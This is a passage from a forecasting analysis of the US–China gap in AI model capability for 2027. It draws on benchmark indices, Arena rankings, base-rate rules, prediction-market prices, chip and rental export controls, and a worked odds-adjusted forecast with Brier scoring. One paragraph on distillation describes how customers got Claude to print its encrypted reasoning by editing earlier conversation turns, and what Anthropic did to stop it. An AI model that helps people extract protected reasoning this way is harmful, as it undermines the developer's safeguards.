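In some rows, a trend probably makes the older years irrelevant. The six-month row went from No to Yes and stayed there, and the 3% row followed a similar path, so there is little reason to use their 2023 Noes to predict 2027.

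For the first-place rows, however, the early years remain relevant, because neither Epoch AI's data nor Arena's shows China steadily approaching first place. In Epoch AI's December 2025 edition, the best American model was 8.5 points ahead of the best Chinese one at the end of 2023, 5.8 at the end of 2024 and 8.7 at the end of 2025. Chinese models improved a great deal over those two years, but so did American ones. On Arena, the gap was 39 points in March 2026, half that by early September and 39 again by November.

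A compromise is to count each year half as much as the one after it. The weights for 2026 back to 2023 are then 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, which add up to 1.875 years. In the six-month row, the Yes years add up to 1.75, so Jeffreys' rule gives (1.75 + 0.5) / (1.875 + 1), or 78%. For the zero rows it gives 17%, up from 10%, but as with the later start, the increase comes from discarding evidence.

### Any moment in the year, or 31 December

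Kimi K3 led the front-end coding board in July but was 14th by mid-October and 23rd by late November. In the last week of November, the best Chinese model on that board was Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, in ninth place, according to IT之家. Chinese models also fell on the video board. IT之家 reported that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the top three in early September, but by mid-November it reported the leading Chinese models in sixth to eighth place.

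A question about 31 December would therefore have missed most of the Chinese successes in the Arena rows. Measuring on that date also makes the ECI lag longer, because the lag grows between Chinese releases. At the end of 2025, China was 8.5 months behind even by the shorter count, although it had been within six months in January and July.

| Definition | Yes at any moment | Jeffreys | Yes on 31 December | Jeffreys |
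|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three on Arena's general text board | 1 | 30% | 0 | 10% |
| First place on a specialised Arena board | 1 or 2 | 30% to 50% | 0 | 10% |
| ECI lag of at most six months | 3 | 70% | 1 or 2 | 30% to 50% |
| ECI lag of at most 12 months | 4 | 90% | 3 or 4 | 70% to 90% |

The year-end column assumes that the Arena boards of late November 2026 won't change much before the year ends, and that V3's score was right in December 2024. The six-month entry for the end of 2026 is uncertain. If Kimi K3 still had China's best score, the lag on 31 December would be about ten or eleven months. Newer Chinese models have probably shortened it, but of the December estimates, 93 days is under the six-month limit and six and a half months is over it.

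Under the 12-month definition, it is unclear whether 2023 counts. On the last day of that year, Yi-34B was 9.6 months behind counting from GPT-4's release, but 13 months behind counting from ChatGPT's.

Changing the date lowers the figures in the six-month row by 20 to 40 percentage points. This is more than the effect of starting in 2024 or giving recent years more weight, so a forecaster should check the question's date rule before deciding which years to include.

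### Comparison with market prices

A fair comparison with past prices can use only the years that had ended when traders and forecasters gave their probabilities. It must also allow for how much time remained. If p is the probability for a full year and f is the fraction of a year left, the chance of a Yes in the remaining time is:

1 − (1 − p)^f

On 20 May 2026, for example, three years had ended without a Chinese model in sole first place on Arena, so Jeffreys' rule gave a chance of 0.5/4, or 12.5%, for a full year. With 225 days left, the remaining fraction of the year, f, was 0.62, so the chance for the rest of 2026 was 1 − 0.875^0.62, or 8%. Polymarket's price that day was also 8%.

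| Question and date | Price or forecast | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, top three within 12 months, autumn 2024 | 24% to 30% | 33% | 25% |
| Kalshi, first place before 2026, on 17 December 2025 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Polymarket, first place by 30 June, in mid-May 2026 | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Polymarket, first place by 31 December, on 20 May 2026 | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Kalshi, first place before 2027, on 8 June 2026 | 12% | 12% | 7% |

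The prices are close to the counts in four of the five cases. The exception is Kalshi's price of 3% with two weeks to go, which was at least twice what either formula gives. Markets usually overprice unlikely outcomes, and that may be enough to explain the difference.

This agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm the formulas. Traders knew much more than the number of past years, including that Alibaba's best model was more than 30 points behind the leaders in May, so they may have arrived at similar numbers for different reasons. Few people traded, and the two formulas give estimates far enough apart that a price has a good chance of landing near one of them.

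All five questions are about a top place on Arena. None covers an ECI lag or the loose wording, so a price of 8% for first place isn't evidence against a 90% chance that China matches last January's best American model.

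## Adjusting the count and stating a forecast for 2027

Forecasting 2027 from the ledger's counts alone means treating it like the previous four years. But a forecaster also knows roughly how far behind China will start the year, and that in the autumn of 2026 it became harder for Chinese developers to get access to chips and American models.

### The pace China would need

At Epoch AI's rate of 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. To draw level by the end of the year, China would have to gain 8 + 14 = 22 points, or 1.6 times the American pace. If the lag is only four and a half months, the gap is about 5 points and China would have to gain 19, or 1.4 times the pace.

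In months, the rate of 14 points cancels out:

required pace, as a multiple of America's = 1 + (L − M) / 12

Here L is China's lag at the start of the year and M is the lag that the question still allows at the end, both in months. M is zero for the strict wording and about three for the middle one. For the loose wording M is 12, because its target is a year old by 31 December. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, which would change the number of points but not these multiples:

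| Wording | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Middle | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Loose | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In Epoch AI's December 2025 edition, China's best score rose by 19.2 points during 2024 and America's by 16.5, so China improved at about 1.2 times the American pace. In 2025 the ratio was 0.75. From the end of 2025 to Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, it was about 1.2 again if Claude Mythos Preview's score was 161, though ending the period on the day of a Chinese release favors China. China's pace in 2025 was still fast enough for the loose wording. Its pace in the other two periods was about fast enough for the middle wording, but not for the strict one.

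Individual Chinese companies don't look much faster. scaling01 estimated in July that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. At Z.ai's rate, closing a 5-point gap with a frontier that rises 14 points a year would take more than two years.

The formula assumes smooth progress, which makes the strict wording look slightly harder to satisfy than it is. Gemini 3 Pro raised the American record by almost 4 points in one day, so a Chinese model released the day before would have been compared with a much lower score.

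### Computing power and chips

China's shortage of compute should lower the forecast only if it gets worse. Chinese companies had far less compute than their American rivals in every year of the ledger, so the counts already reflect the shortage.

In Epoch AI's best-known comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, but those are two start-ups, and the comparison leaves out giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance. China does not fare much better when its whole industry is counted. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

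In April, Epoch AI tentatively linked the steady gap in capability to a steady gap in compute. It saw reasons for both gaps to grow, including the large data centres under construction in America, and thought the capability gap unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. American companies can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, as saying that the gap might actually be widening, though two months later he was promising to match Claude Fable 5.

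*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Huawei's Ascend 910C had a third of the computing power of Nvidia's B200. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, was 3.2 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the B200. Chinese chips had been improving faster in bandwidth, and Blablová and Rahman thought they might draw level in the next generation. That now looks unlikely, because Tom's Hardware lists 4 terabytes a second for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and at least 19.2 for Nvidia's Rubin. The American advantage in bandwidth has therefore grown from 2.5 times to almost five.

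Production was an even bigger problem in 2025. At SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fewer than half the chips worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei made about 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Huawei has since increased production. It also links huge numbers of weaker chips into clusters that it says approach the performance of the best American hardware. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that two new Huawei chips are due in 2027.

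### Rented chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips that American rules barred them from importing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand would go to Chinese customers, who had reserved it for five to seven years.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on 16 November to stop this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), which writes "SI" for AI, reports that some data centres already serving Chinese customers must also obtain permission by 17 February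 2027, and that BIS will decide case by case.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that such rentals would supply 24% of China's compute at the end of 2026 and 31% at the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives illustrative figures of about a fifth of China's compute at present and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in larger clusters.

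In ChinaTalk's model, every 10% of the rented compute that the rule blocks sets back China's supply of frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would therefore require blocking a little under 60% of it. The effect on models in 2027 should be smaller, because the delay builds up over two years and ChinaTalk expects the capability gap to be narrower than the compute gap.

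Enforcement is the largest unknown. The rule exempts chips that run only "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is TikTok's owner, ByteDance. If BIS reads the exemption broadly, much of that capacity could stay in Chinese hands. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. But Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* points out that American companies could take over the chips that Chinese customers lose, which would widen the gap further.

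Reports of delays appeared within days. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, better defences against distillation had already delayed the model and the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which relies heavily on overseas rentals, expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses them entirely, and Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027.

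These accounts are anonymous and describe plans, and companies under new restrictions have some reason to emphasise the damage. But Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that spare rental capacity has appeared in the region, which would be hard to explain if nobody were obeying the rule.

Fewer releases mean fewer chances to come close. If each major Moonshot release has a 7% chance of satisfying the middle wording, the chance that at least one of two releases in a year does so is 1 − 0.93², or 13.5%. The effect on China's overall chance is smaller because other developers depend less on rentals. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November and claimed that its new design matches models three to four times its size.

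### Defences against distillation

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that it had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extract from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that this is the company's own measurement and that nobody has audited it.

Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic encrypts this text before customers receive it. But according to an Anthropic support page, customers could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by making certain edits to the earlier part of a conversation. The company now restricts such edits. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes other measures, including limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage filter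 that blocks attempts to extract it, and charges for blocked requests.

A 99% cut may still leave a lot of text. One percent of the estimated 1.5 trillion tokens in Alibaba's alleged exchanges with Claude is 15 billion, almost four times what DeepSeek needed to pass much of R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models. However, only part of the text in Alibaba's exchanges was reasoning, and a frontier model has to learn a much wider range of skills.

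The best evidence that the defences work comes from the developers they target. The sources in The Business Times say the defences have slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot has started to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

Losing distillation altogether would be serious. If a Chinese company has a tenth of its rival's compute and distillation makes that compute go three times as far, its effective disadvantage is about three to one instead of ten to one. But Chinese developers still have other models to distil from, so one company's better filter won't remove the whole benefit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the defences against distillation to affect minor releases soonest, because these depend mostly on post-training, and the chip restrictions to matter more for flagships.

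### Models that American companies hold back

Delays to American models make Chinese AI more likely to look comparable. In June, the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, Hindustan Times reported. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. OpenAI also delayed the public release of GPT-5.6, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 seemed to catch up in July mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models.

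Suppose a new Chinese model is four and a half months behind, and American companies then start waiting two months longer to release each new model. Once China is competing with the delayed models, its public lag falls to two and a half months. That satisfies the middle wording even if Chinese developers have not sped up and the gap between the two countries' internal models has not narrowed. A pause in training would have a different effect, because it would also slow the internal frontier.

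The three wordings date a model from the day outsiders could first use it. Delaying a release changes that date, but switching Fable 5 off for a few weeks in June did not. Delays also have a drawback for China, because nobody can distil a model that isn't available, and a company that has waited may release several improvements at once.

China could also hold models back. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* expected a Chinese model to match Claude Mythos's cyber capabilities before long, and asked whether Beijing would license such models, lock them down or let companies release them freely. A locked-down Chinese model would not count under any of the three wordings.

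### Harder tests and revised scores

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so measuring all models on one fixed set is a mistake. *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (Exame, 2026) reports, for example, that GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a test of command-line work, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 85. On a test of long programming tasks, it scored 13 to Opus's 26. Replacing the first kind of test with the second would therefore widen the gap on an index.

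Revisions to the Intelligence Index make old and new scores hard to compare. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. In late November, the best Chinese model on the revised index scored 47.

Earlier ECI scores can also shift by a few points. Globaia, which republishes the data, explains that Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and recalculates the other scores as it adds models and tests. A 2-point shift in one model's score is equivalent to about seven weeks, more than half of the 90 days that the middle wording allows. Such a shift could favour either country, so it widens the forecast's range without moving its centre.

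### Two extrapolations that disagree

scaling01's trend lines, which cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI, use data up to July 2026. A note at the end of his article moves the first date to early 2027, and his separate curve for Moonshot overtakes Anthropic's in February of that year.

scaling01 fitted an S-shaped curve to each country's records because the Artificial Analysis index can't exceed 100. The crossing of the two curves depends on China keeping up the unusually fast progress it had made since about autumn 2025. It also depends on the index continuing to test much the same skills, and on the American models on sale in July representing what American companies could do. He has doubts about China's progress, which he thinks may be partly due to distillation, training for well-known tests or a lucky stretch of data.

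He fitted straight lines to the ECI, which has no upper limit. He assumed that neither country would break its trend, so the result doesn't account for the possibility that China will be first to make another advance like reasoning models. The result also depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, although he still found no crossing when he left that model out.

The releases of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against the first extrapolation. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Fable 5.2 scored 65. If we treat the scores as percentages and convert them to odds, as scaling01's S-shaped curve implies, the American leader's odds rose from 1.1 times to 2.1 times those of the Chinese model. Part of this increase comes from the revised tests and part from the new American models.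 To overtake Anthropic in February, Moonshot would have to gain more than 18 points in about ten weeks, and its next flagship probably isn't due until the summer.

China could still lead in late 2027, but the gap would have to start shrinking soon. Opinions, like the curves, have closely followed the latest releases. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that America's lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. By November, Tom's Hardware was discussing a possible gap of nine months. The ECI extrapolation is the better guide for 2027 because it accounts for differences in test difficulty and uses the measure that the three wordings rely on.

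### A worked forecast for 2027

This forecast is an illustration. Its starting probabilities come from applying Jeffreys' rule to the ledger, with the disputed middle year counted as half a Yes. The adjustments to those probabilities are judgements that a reader can replace.

The easiest way to adjust a probability p is to convert it to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the odds by a positive factor, and convert back with odds / (1 + odds). The result stays between 0% and 100%.

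| Step | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 10%, odds 0.111 | 20%, odds 0.250 | 90%, odds 9.00 |
| Required pace | × 0.4 = 0.044 | × 0.8 = 0.200 | × 1 = 9.00 |
| Chips and rental curbs | × 0.7 = 0.031 | × 0.7 = 0.140 | × 0.6 = 5.40 |
| Defences against distillation | × 0.9 = 0.028 | × 0.9 = 0.126 | × 0.9 = 4.86 |
| Withheld American models | × 1.5 = 0.042 | × 1.4 = 0.176 | × 1.2 = 5.83 |
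| Risk that Epoch AI has no score in time | × 0.9 = 0.038 | × 0.9 = 0.159 | × 0.9 = 5.25 |
| **Probability** | **4%** | **14%** | **84%** |
| **Range** | **2% to 8%** | **7% to 26%** | **70% to 92%** |

The strict wording gets the largest adjustment, because China has not come near the necessary pace over any full year. The middle wording needs only slightly more than China's usual pace, and the loose wording needs much less.

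The other multipliers come from simple scenarios. For the rental curbs, suppose strict enforcement has a 50% chance and would cut the probability under the loose wording from 90% to 79%. The average is 84.5%, which multiplies the original odds by about 0.6. For withheld models, suppose long American delays have a 25% chance and would raise the probability under the middle wording from 11% to 26%. The average is about 15%, which multiplies the original odds by about 1.4. Withheld models also help China under the loose wording, because a model still secret on 1 January does not raise the target.

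China met the loose wording in November 2023, May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026, so it had more than five months to spare in each of the last two years. If the American record stays on Epoch AI's trend, it will be about 169 points on 1 January 2027. scaling01's trend line for China reaches 161 on 7 March, and at Moonshot's pace the other 8 points would take seven months, so China would reach 169 in early October, with less than three months to spare. At the late end of scaling01's range, it would miss the deadline by a few weeks. A forecast somewhat below the ledger's 90% therefore seems right, even without the new restrictions.

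The low end of each range applies the multipliers for chips and distillation twice and leaves out the one for withheld models. The high end does the opposite. Starting from Laplace's rule instead of Jeffreys' would give 6% for the strict wording and 74% for the loose one, both within the ranges. But the ranges don't cover every error. For example, the multiplication treats the steps as separate, though they overlap because a shortage of chips is one reason China's pace has been slow.

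### What to watch during the year

| Date | Observation | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The American ECI record | Above 169 lowers the loose probability, below 169 raises it |
| 1 January 2027 | Whether any Chinese model has about 160 points, the level Tang Jie promised | Yes raises all three |
| 17 February | Whether overseas data centres obtain licences for Chinese customers | Many licences raise all three, refusals lower them |
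| 31 March | Whether GLM-5.5 is out, and its score | A further delay lowers all three |
| Mid-2027 | Whether Kimi K4 is out, and its lag | A lag of under four months raises the middle probability |
| No date yet | DeepSeek's V5 model | A score near the American record raises all three |
| Any time | American companies hold finished models for several months longer | Raises the strict and middle probabilities |

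DeepSeek's V5 may be the most informative model, because Hindustan Times's sources say the company has been training it on Huawei's chips. If V5 is strong, the rental curbs matter less than assumed in the table. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

Each observation multiplies the odds of Yes by the ratio of its probability if the answer is Yes to its probability if the answer is No. Suppose GLM-5.5 appears by 31 March with a score close to the American record, and a forecaster thinks this is three times as likely if the middle wording resolves Yes as if it resolves No. The odds then rise from 0.159 to 0.476, and the probability rises from 14% to 32%.

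### Scoring the forecast

Epoch AI's table of 31 January 2028 will settle all three questions. The usual way to score the probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely wrong one. If only the loose wording resolves Yes, the three scores are 0.04² = 0.0016, 0.14² = 0.0196 and (0.84 − 1)² = 0.0256, which average about 0.016.

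Because a Yes under a stricter wording is also a Yes under the looser ones, only four results are possible:

| Result for 2027 | Forecast probability | Score of 4%, 14%, 84% | Score of the ledger alone: 10%, 20%, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only loose is Yes | 70% | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| All three are No | 16% | 0.242 | 0.287 |
| Middle and loose are Yes | 10% | 0.256 | 0.220 |
| All three are Yes | 4% | 0.562 | 0.487 |

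A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. The adjusted forecast scores better than the ledger in the first two cases and worse in the last two, so comparing their scores tests whether the adjustments improved the forecast.

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their real belief. If they believe the probability is 14% and report r, the expected score is 0.14(1 − r)² + 0.86r², which is lowest, and therefore best, when r is 0.14.

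One year is far too little to judge a method by. If only the loose wording resolves Yes, the adjusted forecast will beat the ledger by 0.004, which could easily be luck. The three answers also depend on the same few model releases, so they provide much less evidence than three independent questions would. The forecaster should record the probabilities on 1 January, score them separately from any later updates, and repeat the exercise each year with the same wordings.
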